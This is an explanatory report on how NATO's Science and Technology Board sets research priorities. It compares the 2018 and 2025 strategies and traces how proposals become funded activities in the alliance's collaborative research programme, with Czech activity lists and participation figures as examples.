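# NATO's Science and Technology Strategy and how the alliance sets its research priorities

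## What is the NATO Science and Technology Board, and what does its strategy say?

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 countries in Europe and North America. Its members run their own defence research and share part of it through a NATO body, the Science and Technology Organization (STO). The Science and Technology Board (STB), a committee of senior defence science officials from the member countries, governs the STO. The Board sets priorities for the shared research and approves the research programme. In 2026 that programme had about 460 activities and involved more than 5,000 scientists and engineers, according to the job advertisement *Vacancy notification Staff Officer Capability Coordination Group (Air) 2026* (NATO STO, 2026).

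Research cooperation is nearly as old as the alliance. In 1952 NATO set up an Advisory Group for Aerospace Research and Development. NATO STO's *CPoW 2024*, the yearly report on the shared programme, describes this group as the STO's predecessor. The STO came out of a reform of NATO's agencies that the allies agreed at their 2010 Lisbon summit, and it began work in 2012. The reform merged an older research organisation with NATO's undersea research centre, according to NATO's *Science and Technology Organization* (2023).

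### The Board, its chair and its staff

The Board reports to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body, in which every member has a seat. It does so through the Military Committee and the Conference of National Armaments Directors. The Military Committee brings together the members' senior officers, who will use the results of the research, and the Conference brings together the officials in charge of buying weapons and equipment.

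Members of the Board typically run their own country's defence research budget and programmes, according to NATO STO's *STO at a Glance* (2022). They have the power to make decisions. Other NATO bodies with an interest in research also send representatives.

The NATO Chief Scientist chairs the Board and is the senior scientific adviser to the Council. Steen Søndergaard, a Danish engineer, has held the post since 1 July 2025. The Council appointed Søndergaard for three years on the Board's recommendation (NATO, 2025). According to the naval news site Seawaves, Søndergaard had directed the Danish Defence Research Center since 2016 and succeeded Bryan Wells, who had served since 2019.

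Below the Board are three executive bodies, each with its own source of money:

- The Office of the Chief Scientist, at NATO headquarters in Brussels, supports the chair and prepares advice for NATO's leaders. The Chief Scientist's own budget pays for that advice.
- The Collaboration Support Office, in Neuilly-sur-Seine on the edge of Paris, looks after the network of researchers. It does no research itself. The French major general Patrick Aufort took it over on 1 July 2026, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *New chief at NATO's research organisation STO*.
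- The Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation, in La Spezia, Italy, has its own scientists and two research ships, and it lives on paying customers. In 2022 its largest customer was Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that works out how allied forces should fight in future.

Most of the STO's work belongs to none of the three. The Collaborative Programme of Work (CPoW) is the full set of research activities that nations carry out together through the STO's committees. A Scientific and Technical Committee is a standing committee that proposes and oversees activities in one field of research, such as sensors or human factors. Most of these committees were called "panels" until recently. A Research Task Group (RTG) is a team of national experts that works on one research problem for up to three years.

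### Strategy, then priorities, then programme

NATO's *Science & Technology Strategy* (2018) describes three layers of documents that connect the Board to a task group. The Board sets objectives through the strategy, which holds broad aims for everyone in NATO who does or uses research. The Board then narrows the work through the S&T Priorities ("S&T" is NATO's shorthand for science and technology), which list specific topics to investigate. It also coordinates the programmes of work, in which the research gets done and scientists and projects first appear.

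The Board has also issued the CPoW Strategy 2024–2030, which covers only its main programme. The strategy's four objectives are mostly about running the programme well: turning ideas into military advantage quickly, making the programme valuable to the nations, attracting talented scientists, and getting results into use on time.

The S&T Priorities formally sit below the strategy, but both versions came out a year before a new strategy. The Board adopted them in 2017 and updated them in 2024, so when ministers endorsed new aims in 2025, the priorities had been revised under the old aims.

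### The strategy of 2018

NATO's first strategy for the newly founded Science and Technology Organization (STO) and related bodies dates from January 2013. NATO judged that by 2018, civil investment and the worldwide spread of technology had eroded its usual lead. The Council approved a replacement strategy on 27 July 2018.

The strategy's three goals were to accelerate capability development, to give political and military leaders timely, targeted advice, and to build capacity through partnerships with other countries, industry and universities. In NATO's language, a "capability" is the means to carry out a military task, usually equipment together with the people and methods to use it. NATO divided the effort into five kinds of work, called "lines of effort", and four "investment areas", which make the work possible.

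| Part of the 2018 strategy | Name | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Line of effort | Stay at the forefront of S&T | Watching research worldwide for trends that may matter to defence |
| Line of effort | Forge and nurture effective partnerships | Joint work with partner countries, companies, universities and bodies such as the European Union |
| Line of effort | Promote prototyping and technology demonstrations | More trials of working equipment, without cutting basic research |
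| Line of effort | Enhance Alliance decision making | Analysis for choices about policy, operations and purchases |
| Line of effort | Focus on Alliance needs to boost impact | Research tied to military needs by way of the S&T Priorities |
| Investment area | Enhance the network of experts | Qualified people from the nations, with tools for working together |
| Investment area | Intensify strategic communications | Faster delivery of findings to those who decide |
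| Investment area | Improve the programmes of work | Work grouped by theme, linked projects and quick studies |
| Investment area | Promote coherence | Closer ties between national programmes and NATO's, with less duplication |

Every year, the Board was to invite NATO's research bodies to present their work under these headings. It was then to review what they had achieved and report to the Council.

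### The strategy of 2025

Defence ministers endorsed the present strategy on 5 June 2025. Ukraine, a NATO partner but not a member, helped draft it. On 5 May 2025, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced that Ukrainian experts were taking part for the first time (*Ministry of Defence joins development of NATO Science and Technology Strategy*, 2025). The ministry added that the strategy would define the Board's policy for six years, but the published text does not mention that period. There is no public record of how much the Ukrainian experts changed. On 14 October 2026, the NATO-Ukraine Council approved a separate strategy to support Ukrainian science (NATO, 2026).

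NATO's *Science & Technology Strategy* (2025) starts from a vision of a research community that is "resourced, safeguarded and energised" so that the alliance can outdo its rivals in using scientific knowledge and new technology. The strategy sets a goal for each of these three qualities.

*Anticipate and Invest* is about having the right topics and people, through systematic forecasting, funding, science education, and recruitment from outside the traditional defence sector. *Safeguard and Protect* is about shielding researchers, meeting places and information from interference by hostile states. *Orchestrate and Energise* is about how NATO's own bodies work together to share information sooner, connect researchers with soldiers, test results in experiments and get them into use.

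The 2025 document keeps the 2018 goals of capability development, advice and partnerships as the things that NATO's research community delivers. Its new goals describe the condition the community must be in to deliver them. By 2025, NATO was more concerned with whether the community's members were well funded, secure and communicating with each other than with what they should produce.

That last worry explains the document's central term, the "NATO S&T Enterprise". The Enterprise is no agency. It is a collective name for eight communities inside NATO that carry out research or use it, most of them with a policy committee of their own:

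- science and technology, which is the STO;
- the military, with Allied Command Transformation in the lead on research matters;
- armaments, under the national armaments directors;
- digital, centred on NATO's communications and information agency;
- defence planning, which works out what forces the allies need;
- innovation, meaning chiefly DIANA, an accelerator for civilian technology with defence uses, and the NATO Investment Fund;
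- science diplomacy, which gives grants for projects with partner countries;
- intelligence, which assesses the science of possible adversaries.

NATO set these bodies up independently of one another, and the strategy aims to "federate" them under a common vision and mission. The corresponding list in 2018 had four areas (armaments, military, command and control, and security), and it has since expanded, mainly to include start-ups and intelligence. The STO is the "focal point of coordination" for the whole Enterprise. But the published strategy gives the Enterprise no head or budget, and it has no equivalent of the yearly review in the 2018 strategy. It also does not mention the Board, which in 2018 was responsible for keeping the strategy on course. NATO may well have settled these matters in internal papers, but outsiders have less to check progress against than they did in 2018.

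### What changed between the two

Research security is the clearest addition to the 2025 strategy. The 2018 strategy treated openness as almost entirely good, and NATO wanted a global scientific community that would reduce threats "even in situations where direct political dialogue is difficult". The Board already worked this way in 2014, when a British official who attended its meeting in Bratislava wrote, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *NATO science and technology strategy shapes the future* (2014), that the partners there ranged from Belarus to Japan. The 2025 text describes Russia as a continuing threat and China as a power seeking influence through technological leadership, neither of which the 2018 text mentions. It also makes protecting the knowledge base one of its three goals. The motto for dealings with outsiders is now "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". The strategy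 keeps partnerships and lists science diplomacy among the objectives of its first goal, so the Board has to pursue both openness and security, and the public text gives no rule for cases where they conflict. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together legislators from the member countries, also planned a general report on research security for 2026.

The other large change is the greater weight on adoption, which means getting a technology into the hands of forces that know how to use it. The 2018 strategy already gave prototypes and demonstrations their own line of effort, but its mission was to maintain a scientific and technological advantage, and use came last in the sequence of generating, sharing and utilising knowledge. The 2025 vision is about the speed of adoption from the start. NATO now argues that superior technology is not enough, and that the alliance must also change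 how it uses the technology it has, fitting it to people, organisations and operations. It also raises a choice, absent from the 2018 strategy, between a few very expensive, sophisticated systems and many cheap ones that work well enough.

Immediately after calling for faster adoption, NATO concedes that putting technologies into operation rapidly takes resourcing and synchronisation "at a level that does not exist in NATO at this time". Ministers thus endorsed a vision along with a statement that the alliance lacks the means to achieve it. The public text doesn't estimate the shortfall or give a sum or date for closing it, but it does state plainly that the means would have to come from the member countries.

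### No ranking of technologies, and no mention of AI

Neither the 2018 strategy nor the 2025 one mentions artificial intelligence (AI) in its running text or ranks any technology above another, so they show little about how much NATO cares about AI. Both refer to "emerging and disruptive" technologies in general. The 2018 document includes a figure on the ten areas of the S&T Priorities, but those areas belong to the separate guidance. If anything, the 2025 strategy aims for breadth, since one objective under *Anticipate and Invest* is to cover every area of science relevant to defence and security.

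The strategy does not rank technologies, so any order of importance has to come from other documents, chiefly the S&T Priorities and the short list of technologies on which defence ministers have focused since 2019. In the press release on the new strategy, NATO (2025) described the first goal as including more investment in "critical S&T areas, such as AI, quantum and biotechnologies", but the press office added those examples. Søndergaard also named AI and biotechnology as among the most consequential technologies for future warfare when asked about personal expectations in an interview published as NATO Defense College's *NATO's Chief Scientist* (2025).

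### What the Board decides and what stays with the nations

Within the STO, the Board adopts the priorities, approves full research activities, directs the committees and the three executive bodies, and recommends a Chief Scientist. It shares responsibility for the strategy with the Council or the ministers, who give final approval.

The Board has little authority outside the STO. The scientists in the programme are employed and paid nationally and work on national priorities, and countries join activities voluntarily. In a 2019 leaflet, the NATO STO estimated that the nations spent €500 million a year on the programme, compared with €6.6 million from NATO's budget to support it. In the 2025 strategy, NATO accepts that the Enterprise's competence and capacity depend on the nations' "sovereign policy and funding decisions". The Board can therefore turn down a proposal, but it cannot order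 a laboratory to take one up or move money from one country's programme to another's.

Much of the Board's influence probably comes through its members, who often control research budgets at home and can act there on the priorities they agree to. This influence is hard to trace from outside because the decisions that follow are national ones. The Bratislava meeting gives some idea of how it works. A NATO summit had just made maritime security a priority, and the Board agreed to direct future cooperation towards it, "perhaps", the British official wrote, through better mine countermeasures or anti-submarine warfare. The same official reported that NATO's research ran almost entirely on pooled national resources and took no additional British funding. Each government still had to decide which of its scientists, if any, would work on the new priority.

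## How do military needs become research priorities?

The Board's turn to maritime research at Bratislava followed a summit decision. NATO also has a standing procedure, the NATO Defence Planning Process (NDPP), for working out what its forces need, and in principle the research priorities follow from it. Defence planners identify the capabilities the alliance needs, Allied Command Transformation defines the military requirements, and the Board issues priorities for research that could help to meet them. Each of these steps exists, but it is harder to establish how strongly each one influences the next, because NATO publishes little of what is passed between them.

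### From defence plans to requirements

The NDPP runs in four-year cycles. Allied governments first agree on political guidance, which sets the number and size of the operations NATO must be able to carry out. NATO's two strategic commands then work out what forces and equipment those operations would take, with Allied Command Transformation in the lead. NATO divides the total among its members as "capability targets" and later reviews each country's progress.

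Allied Command Transformation is also responsible for keeping the military requirements consistent with the S&T Priorities, but it is hard to see how it does this. The 2018 strategy mentions the command only for its foresight analysis and its experiments with new concepts. The chapters on priorities in the STO's yearly reports for 2021 to 2024 don't mention it.

NATO was clearer in 2018 about what the Board looks for. It described the Priorities as "firmly rooted in the Alliance's needs", as the NDPP expresses them, and named two things that drive them: broad applicability to military requirements, and opportunities that arise from new technology. A topic qualifies under the first by being useful to many capabilities, so it doesn't have to come from any single capability target. Opportunities don't depend on a stated need, so a new kind of sensor can become a priority because scientists have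 shown that it is possible.

Timing is another difficulty. Most national capability targets fall due within six years, according to Wilton Park's *Full working group findings and recommendations* (2023), the report of a conference at a British government venue. But the S&T Priorities are meant for medium- to long-term research.

Research on hypersonic flight shows how long that can take. Vojenský technický ústav's *Navrhy novych aktivit NATO STO podzim 2024* (2024), a list of new STO activities from the Czech military research institute, includes an Exploratory Team due to start in January 2025. Such a team is small and tests whether an idea deserves a full activity. This one was to study the point at which the thin layer of air along a hypersonic vehicle's skin turns from smooth to turbulent, which sharply increases heating. The institute's later list, Vojenský technický ústav's *navrhy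 novych aktivit nato sto jaro 2026* (2026), has a Research Task Group of the same title starting in January 2027. If the group takes its full three years, it will finish around the start of 2030. It will produce better predictions of airflow, but developing a missile would take much more work. By early 2030, a country that received a six-year target in 2025 would have about a year left to design, test, buy and field something.

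Research that starts now therefore mostly serves targets that planners have not yet written. With this in mind, the working group at Wilton Park wanted NATO to prioritize technologies that are mature or likely to mature by 2035, so that the allies could build them into the planning cycles of 2023–2026 and 2027–2030. What technology will soon permit would then also influence what planners ask for.

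### Ten areas and 42 targets

The Priorities of 2017 name ten areas of research, which the Board broke down into 42 specific research goals called "targets of emphasis". NATO STO's *2021 Collaborative Programme of Work* (2021) lists the areas but gives only the number of targets, and a public list of the 42 is hard to find.

The table pairs each area with a new activity from the 2026 Czech list. Vojenský technický ústav does not assign activities to areas, so the matches are based only on subject.

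| Area in the 2017 Priorities | A new activity of 2026 that would fit |
|---|---|
| Precision engagement | Trade-offs in striking time-critical targets |
| Advanced human performance and health | Advanced tourniquet techniques |
| Cultural, social and organisational behaviours | Willingness to defend, among civilians and soldiers |
| Information analysis and decision support | Visual analytics for human-centred AI |
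| Data collection and processing | Effects of large wind farms on radar |
| Communications and networks | Next-generation communication networks |
| Autonomy | Certification of autonomous systems |
| Power and energy | Detonation combustion for military propulsion |
| Platforms and materials | Two-dimensional materials for defence |
| Advanced systems concepts | Deception across several military domains |

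Almost everything on the Czech list fits at least one of the ten areas. A small team on intellectual property rules may be one of the few exceptions. "Advanced systems concepts" alone could cover almost any new weapon or way of fighting.

The targets are narrower, but together the 42 still cover a wide range of research. At the start of 2021, the programme had close to 350 activities, including Exploratory Teams, or about eight per target. In 2026 it has some 460, or about eleven per target. These are averages, so some targets may have dozens of activities and others none. To know whether the alliance was neglecting a target, a government would need the list of targets and a count of the activities under each.

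The STO describes two uses for the targets. Scientists can base a new proposal on a target, or a committee can use the list to verify that a proposal is consistent with the Priorities. Basing proposals on targets could change what people work on, but the committee's check can only stop work that doesn't fit, and it probably stops very little because the list is so broad.

*NATO IST Panel Faaliyetleri* (2019), a letter to universities from Turkey's Council of Higher Education (Yükseköğretim Kurulu), gives a glimpse of the practice through seven draft proposals from the STO's information technology panel. The proposal form had a heading for military relevance but none for the S&T Priorities. Only one draft, on getting different countries' unmanned ground vehicles to work together, cited the Priorities. Its drafters named two of the ten areas, autonomy and communications, but no target of emphasis,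 and they dated the Priorities to 2016. They also planned to continue an earlier group's work, so the idea can hardly have come from the Priorities. The drafters of another proposal, for shared machine-learning infrastructure, appealed to the panel's own special focus instead.

The seven drafts do not seem to have started from the list of 42 targets. But they are a small sample from one panel, and several were half empty. The panel may also have checked them against the targets later, at a stage that left no public record.

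### The late revision

In its report for 2021, NATO STO promised to update the Priorities that same year. The 2017 version was still current in its *2022 Collaborative Programme of Work* (2022) and *Collaborative Programme of Work 2023* (2023), and neither repeated the promise. The update appears in the *Collaborative Programme of Work 2024* (2024), which describes the guidance as "adopted in 2017 and updated this year".

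By then the Priorities were seven years old. The NDPP had completed one cycle and begun another, and Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. None of the yearly reports explains the delay. The pandemic may have contributed, since the STO's research teams could not meet in person in 2020 and about a third of the programme was running late at the start of 2021.

It is also unclear what the Board changed. The 2024 report gives the same totals as before, ten areas and 42 targets, but does not name the areas. The Board may have revised the areas and targets without changing how many there are, or the STO's staff may have copied the figures from earlier editions, whose wording on this point is nearly identical. The updated text, like the list of targets, is hard to find in public. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the Board raised or dropped any priorities because of the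 war in Ukraine.

### Shorter lists and quicker studies

The S&T Priorities are only one source of guidance for the research committees. NATO STO's *2019 STO Collaborative Programme of Work* (2019) explained that the programme had historically grown from the bottom up, out of technological opportunities that the nations brought forward. The organisation planned to keep that approach but use three themes, including autonomy, to focus it.

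In October of the same year, defence ministers approved a roadmap for emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs). The roadmap is classified, but NATO has published the names of the technologies. The first seven were space, data, AI, autonomy, hypersonics, quantum technology and biotechnology. The STO expected others to follow, such as novel materials, and by 2022 it counted eight.

The 2024 list had nine technologies. NATO had added novel materials and manufacturing, energy and propulsion, and next-generation communication networks, widened biotechnology to include human enhancement, and dropped data. According to Wilton Park's conference account, *Science and technology trends* (2025), data was removed because it had come to be seen as mature. Since a technology can leave the list because it has succeeded, the list reflects what NATO thinks is still changing and is a poor guide to what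 its forces need most.

Unlike the Priorities, the EDT list is short enough to remember and has the authority of ministers. But it was also delayed. In 2021 the STO announced a strategy for implementing the roadmap, and the 2023 report still described that strategy as a future step.

NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) takes up the list at its yearly Plans and Programmes Workshop. In 2021, participants were to choose focus areas among the emerging and disruptive technologies and outline a programme for several years ahead. For 2022, the STO planned to have them review the breadth and depth of existing and planned work on each technology, then search the rest of the programme for topics that needed a concerted effort. Such a review can expose gaps, but it starts from what the nations have already chosen to study.

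In public information, the programme's links to the EDT list are clearer than its links to the 42 targets. NATO's STO created a committee for "Technology and Science Incubation" in 2024, according to its *STO Highlights*. All seven of the committee's activities on the 2026 Czech list concern quantum technology or biotechnology. A new task group on "Next Generation Communication Networks" has the same name as one of the EDTs. Neither fact proves that the list came first, since scientists' interest in a technology may have put it on the list.

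The Board has also set up instruments of its own, because it saw a need for "more tailored tools" on topics that cut across several committees:

- *Strategic Initiatives* gather people from different fields around one problem and try to achieve results that no single committee could. In 2018 NATO tied such initiatives to time-sensitive needs, which it drew from defence planning priorities, summits and ministers' meetings.
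- *CPoW Challenges* are short analyses of a key topic that should trigger new research activities. Four nations were working on them by the time of the 2023 report, with some early results.
- *Von Kármán horizon-scanning studies*, named after the aerodynamicist who founded the STO's predecessor, usually last a year. They tell senior leaders about a new technology that could upset existing plans, and they need not lead to any research.

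The Initiatives come closest to filling the timing gap between defence planning and the Priorities, since a summit decision can start one without waiting for a revision of the whole list. They also add to the guidance a committee has to consider, which by 2024 comprised two strategies, ten areas, 42 targets, nine EDTs and any initiatives and challenges then running. A proposer with a sound idea could easily find support for it somewhere in this guidance.

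### Following a need towards a research topic

NATO's capability targets are classified, but its Aggregated Demand Signal publicly summarises its priority needs. The document lists five problems for industry to help solve by 2035: land combat, air and missile defence, long-range strike, medical care, and logistics. NATO based these on generic capabilities that would meet its defence planning requirements, so they are about as close as outsiders can get to the output of the NATO Defence Planning Process (NDPP).

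NATO warns, for example, that swarms of autonomous drones will greatly complicate existing air defences. It asks for systems that are hard to saturate and have a good "cost-per hit ratio", and it draws attention to the cost of each round and the number available. The worry is that an attacker with many cheap drones can exhaust a defender who has few, expensive interceptors.

This need should lead to one of the S&T Priorities, but it is impossible to tell which without the 42 targets, because counter-drone work could belong to precision engagement, autonomy, data collection or platforms. Among the activities, the Czech list of 2026 has an Exploratory Team on using uncrewed ground vehicles against massed drones, which was due to start in July 2026, and a task group that will use modelling and simulation to assess how well counter-drone systems work, due to start in February 2027. Both fit the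 stated need, and the Exploratory Team's interest in massed attack fits it closely. But only their subject connects them to the Demand Signal, which NATO addressed to companies and investors and which does not mention the STO. The Czech list does not give the origin of any activity.

A match between a research topic and a stated military need is weak evidence that the need prompted the research. For example, NATO asks for casualty evacuation that works in extreme weather, and a task group on combat casualty care in extreme cold was due to start in March 2026. But Vojenský technický ústav had already listed the group in 2024. As early as 2021, the STO's medical panel had combat casualty care among its main interests, because it expected future battlefields to make rapid evacuation to surgery much harder. Planners and scientists may have identified the problem separately, or both may have listened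 to the same army doctors.

The STO has more fully documented one case in which a military need led to a research result without going through the NDPP. According to the STO, one country reported that its military vehicles kept getting stuck and that it wanted to improve their mobility across different terrains. Fourteen other countries turned out to be working on the same problem or planning to. A team of 53 scientists and engineers spent three years on it and produced a new version of NATO's reference mobility model, software that predicts how a vehicle will behave on given ground. The 2021 programme included a group to draft recommendations for standardising the model.

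The STO chose this story to advertise its programme, so it is hardly typical. It does show that a need can reach researchers quickly when a government raises it directly and others share it. The STO says the project began because of that government and reached its size because of the fourteen others. It doesn't mention the S&T Priorities or a capability target.

### The Capability Coordination Groups

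NATO is adding Capability Coordination Groups (CCGs) to link its research committees with the people who develop military capabilities. Each group will cover one military domain, such as air, and draw its members from the allied countries and NATO's own bodies. The NATO STO job advertisement for an officer to support the air group describes the work in some detail.

The officer will first recruit more members to the group and work with them to identify the most important capability gaps and the research that could help close them. The officer will then work with the committees' leaders to draw up roadmaps and compare the committees' existing programmes with them. Where a roadmap shows a gap, the officer can recommend a new activity to a committee. The officer will also help scientists write proposals, especially the part on military relevance, and assess the relevance of new proposals from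 the committees. Results should return by the same route, so that equipment developers hear about useful research sooner.

A roadmap of this kind could link a stated gap to a named research activity, a connection that is missing in the counter-drone case. It is unclear from the advertisement whether NATO will publish any of these roadmaps. The groups can only recommend and advise, with no stated power to approve or block a proposal.

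The earlier link between needs and research may have been weak. The STO already relied on its committees to provide "a communication link to military users", but in 2021 volunteers led those committees part-time, usually on top of their normal duties. If NATO now hires full-time staff to collect information on capability gaps and explain military relevance, the volunteers probably could not do enough of this work. The officer's task of informing researchers about "urgent capability gaps" also suggests that researchers were not learning about these gaps from the S&T Priorities, which look years ahead and took seven years to update.

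There is evidence against reading too much into this. The Board judged the programme to be in "good health" in 2022, shortly before it began planning the reforms. The programme has also grown by about a third since 2021 and may simply have outgrown the old link. Much of the advertisement concerns getting finished research into use, so NATO may have been at least as worried about whether results were used as about where topics came from.

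The groups have had little time to change anything. The air post was to run for three years from 1 October 2026, and the STO had provisionally scheduled the interviews for the same week.

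## How does a research idea enter the programme of work?

Research can start only if at least four nations are willing to do the work and all the others consent. An officer in the new air group can help a scientist write a proposal but cannot start the research. NATO STO calls this a "voluntary and low-bureaucracy" model, and its yearly reports from 2021 to 2024 give the same basic rules.

### From idea to approval

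A research idea can come from a government, a scientist or engineer in the network, a committee member or a NATO body. Whoever proposes it must then find at least four nations to support it with people and money.

Each committee holds two business meetings a year, in spring and autumn, each lasting two to five days. If an idea is still vague, the committee can poll the countries present on whether they would commit resources and take part, and then set up an Exploratory Team. The team studies whether the idea is feasible and, if it is, completes a Technical Activity Proposal (TAP), the document used to seek approval for a new activity. An idea with strong backing can skip the exploratory stage. In its 2021 report, NATO STO described Exploratory Teams as essential for young and new scientists who need to work out the scope of a proposal.

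The committee must endorse the TAP unanimously, though only four countries have to contribute and the rest just have to refrain from objecting. Even a country with nobody working on a subject can therefore stop others from studying it together.

A committee can approve an Exploratory Team by itself, but a full activity also needs approval from the Board, which decides by a "silence procedure". The proposal goes to the Board's members with a deadline and passes if nobody objects in time. NATO STO's reports for 2021, 2023 and 2024 give the deadline as two weeks. The 2022 report gives it as three weeks, without explaining the difference.

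Letting the Board approve proposals by silence between meetings saves months. In 2024 the Board met in March and September, while the vehicle technology panel met in late May and mid-October. If the Board had decided only at its own meetings, a proposal endorsed in May would have waited almost four months, and one endorsed in October about five. The procedure also favours approval, since a member who never opens the document counts as agreeing. By then the member's own country has normally accepted the proposal in the committee, so an objection would often mean overruling a national colleague. Public counts of such objections are hard to find.

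The Plans and Programmes Workshop comes before all of this each year. In 2024 it was held in Paris in mid-February, a month before the Board's spring meeting and nearly two months before the first committee met. The workshop has no vote in the approval process. It can draw attention to a neglected topic, but the topic still needs the support of four nations.

A task group then has up to three years from its first meeting to complete its work. It finishes with a technical report and may also hold a "cooperative demonstration of technology", in which several countries try out equipment or software together. For 2021, the STO planned 13 such demonstrations and more than 100 reports and volumes of meeting proceedings. It posts the publicly releasable documents on its website.

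Task groups can run past the three-year limit. One on airflow over swept wings was already running at the start of 2021, and the STO still listed it as continuing in 2024. The pandemic is a likely reason for the overrun.

### One idea, step by step

Vojenský technický ústav's *Návrhy nových aktivit Organizace pro vědu a technologie NATO*, the Czech list of new activities from autumn 2024, includes an Exploratory Team called "Stability & Control and Loads Predictions of NATO Military Vehicles". The team, numbered AVT-ET-256 after the Applied Vehicle Technology panel, was due to start on 1 January 2025. Its subject is how to predict whether a vehicle, such as a fighter aircraft, will stay stable and respond to its controls, and what forces its structure must bear.

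The 2026 list from Vojenský technický ústav (2026) includes a task group with the same title. This group, AVT-436, starts on 1 January 2027, two years after the small team started. If it runs its full term, it will work until about the end of 2029.

The panel was working on the subject before the Exploratory Team began. In 2021 it started a task group, AVT-351, on better computation and "Stability and Control Prediction for NATO Military Vehicles". The group was still running in 2024, and its three years would have ended at about the time the Exploratory Team began. The public lists do not link the three activities, but the titles are so similar that the Exploratory Team probably continued the work of AVT-351. Some of the scientists who proposed AVT-436 had probably worked together for years, which would make it much easier for them than for a newcomer to find four willing nations. The lists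 do not name the nations behind any of the three activities.

AVT-436 is typical of its panel. The autumn 2024 list has eight Exploratory Teams on vehicle technology. Four reappear in 2026 as task groups with the same titles, and three others have close counterparts, on 3D printing, launching drones from ships and engines that burn fuel by detonation. The eighth, on wildfires at military ranges, has no obvious successor.

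Seven out of eight is a high pass rate for teams meant to find out whether an idea deserves more work. This may be because weak ideas fail earlier, when the committee polls the nations, or because the teams repair proposals they could have rejected. These figures cover one panel in one season, and others may be stricter.

Some activities moved faster. An Exploratory Team on protecting aircrew from noise was due to start in April 2025, and a task group on the same subject followed in June 2026. Others were delayed. The start date for a task group on tourniquets moved from April 2025 in the 2024 list to March 2026 in the 2026 list. Preliminary work on robots that detect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards was delayed by 17 months, with the Exploratory Team's start moving from January 2025 to June 2026. Vojenský technický ústav does not give reasons, and some of the dates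 may only have been provisional.

### What the programme consists of

At the start of 2021 the programme had 298 activities, of which 213 were Research Task Groups. It also had 47 Exploratory Teams, which the STO does not formally count as activities.

| Type | What it does | January 2021 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Task Group | Works on one research problem for up to three years | 213 | 199 |
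| Exploratory Team | Tests whether an idea deserves a full activity | 47 | 63 |
| Workshop, specialists' meeting or symposium | Brings experts together for two to four days | 42 | 44 |
| Lecture series or technical course | Teaches scientists or military decision-makers | 17 | 15 |
| Specialist Team | Reacts quickly to a special request | 10 | 15 |
| Support Project | Helps one country with a national project | 9 | 5 |
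| Long-term study or AGARDograph | Looks 10 to 20 years ahead, or sums up one technical subject | 7 | 2 |
| Total | | 345 | 343 |

The total barely changed in three years, but the number of Exploratory Teams grew by a third. Many of those teams would have led to task groups in 2025 and 2026, which may partly explain why the STO had about 460 activities by the summer of 2026. Summer counts also tend to be higher than January ones because new activities join the programme after each round of meetings, about 30 of them in a typical spring. The STO does not say whether the 460 include Exploratory Teams.

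For urgent problems, the STO also has the Military Application Study, a short study of how technology could fix a shortcoming in equipment or procedures. The programme included none at either date. A committee that wanted a quick answer apparently used a Specialist Team or waited for a task group.

### Who pays

In 2021 the Collaboration Support Office had a budget of €6.37 million, of which €3.65 million went to staff and €1.26 million to the programme itself. The rest went to buildings, computers, publications and other running costs. The programme money averaged less than €4,000 per activity or Exploratory Team, which might help with a meeting but could not pay for research.

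The nations provide the resources for the research, mostly by lending people and equipment. A letter from Vojenský technický ústav reminds Czech scientists that the STO is not a grant organisation. Taking part is free, but NATO covers a participant's costs only in exceptional cases. For 2026 and 2027, the Czech defence ministry may pay academics' travel costs in selected cases, in line with its own research priorities, so a Czech professor whose topic four other governments want to study might still need to find travel money elsewhere.

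Nobody seems to have a firm figure for what the research is worth. In its report for 2023, NATO STO valued more than 300 activities at around €300 million in total, or roughly €1 million each over their lifetime. This is hard to reconcile with its 2019 estimate that nations spent €500 million a year on the programme. The two figures must measure different things, and the STO does not explain how it arrived at either.

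### Who takes part and who leads

NATO STO published a breakdown by country in 2022. The table shows the eight countries with the most members in the programme.

| Country | Members | Activities joined | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 786 | 226 | 100 |
| United Kingdom | 489 | 205 | 51 |
| Germany | 460 | 218 | 56 |
| Netherlands | 289 | 183 | 42 |
| Turkey | 284 | 116 | 6 |
| Canada | 248 | 167 | 54 |
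| France | 213 | 120 | 11 |
| Italy | 211 | 113 | 11 |

The United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada supplied 57 per cent of all members, including those from four partner countries, and 78 per cent of the leaders. Size alone does not explain their share of the leaders. Turkey had more members than Canada but only a ninth as many leaders. Sweden, which had not yet joined NATO, had one more leader than France. Twelve of the thirty allies at the time supplied no leaders.

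The five countries could meet the four-nation rule on their own, but Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could agree on a shared problem and still be one nation short. Smaller allies can stop a topic by objecting in a committee, but that power doesn't help them start one. The figures also don't show who proposed each activity, and a Dutch scientist may lead a group that began with a Portuguese idea.

Most activities probably have well over the minimum number of countries. The third column adds up to about 2,080 national participations, including those of partners, in what were then nearly 300 activities, or an average of about seven countries per activity.

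That average helps make sense of a British estimate that the STO often quotes. Britain took part in roughly 70 per cent of the programme and reckoned it got back about ten times what it put in, through knowledge and access to other countries' facilities and equipment. If seven countries share the cost of a project equally and each counts the whole project as its gain, each can report a return of seven to one. Britain may have calculated its ten to one in a similar way, although the STO does not give the method. A ratio of this kind mainly measures how much the partners spent, and it would be just as high if the armed forces never used the results.

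### The strategy to 2030 and the new committees

In 2022 the Board set up an informal working group, "CPoW 2030", to review the STO and recommend reforms. The Board approved the CPoW Strategy 2024–2030 the following year. According to NATO STO's *2024 Highlights*, the strategy has four general objectives and also calls for specific changes to the organisation, its support office and the wider network.

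The first big change was the committee on Technology and Science Incubation, due to begin work in 2025. One of its two themes was quantum technology, and the programme already had 31 activities related to it. The older panels divided their work by field, but these activities covered subjects as different as sensors, secure communication and vehicle design. The new committee was to decide which of them to take on.

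The larger reorganisation came on 1 July 2026. Vojenský technický ústav told Czech researchers that most of the committees had changed their names, focus and research priorities. It did not explain which committee took over each old panel's work, but new activities still carry the old panels' letters in their numbers, so the list of activities is a good guide. For example, AVT-436 now belongs to Platform Systems and Technologies.

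| Committee since 1 July 2026 | Panel its activities come from | New activities on the 2026 Czech list |
|---|---|---|
| Command, Control, Communication, Computing, Cyber and Information | Information Systems Technology | 24 |
| Human Systems, Performance and Medicine | Human Factors and Medicine | 20 |
| Sensing Technologies | Sensors and Electronics Technology | 12 |
| Platform Systems and Technologies | Applied Vehicle Technology | 11 |
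| Systems, Analysis and Concepts | System Analysis and Studies, with part of Systems Concepts and Integration | 10 |
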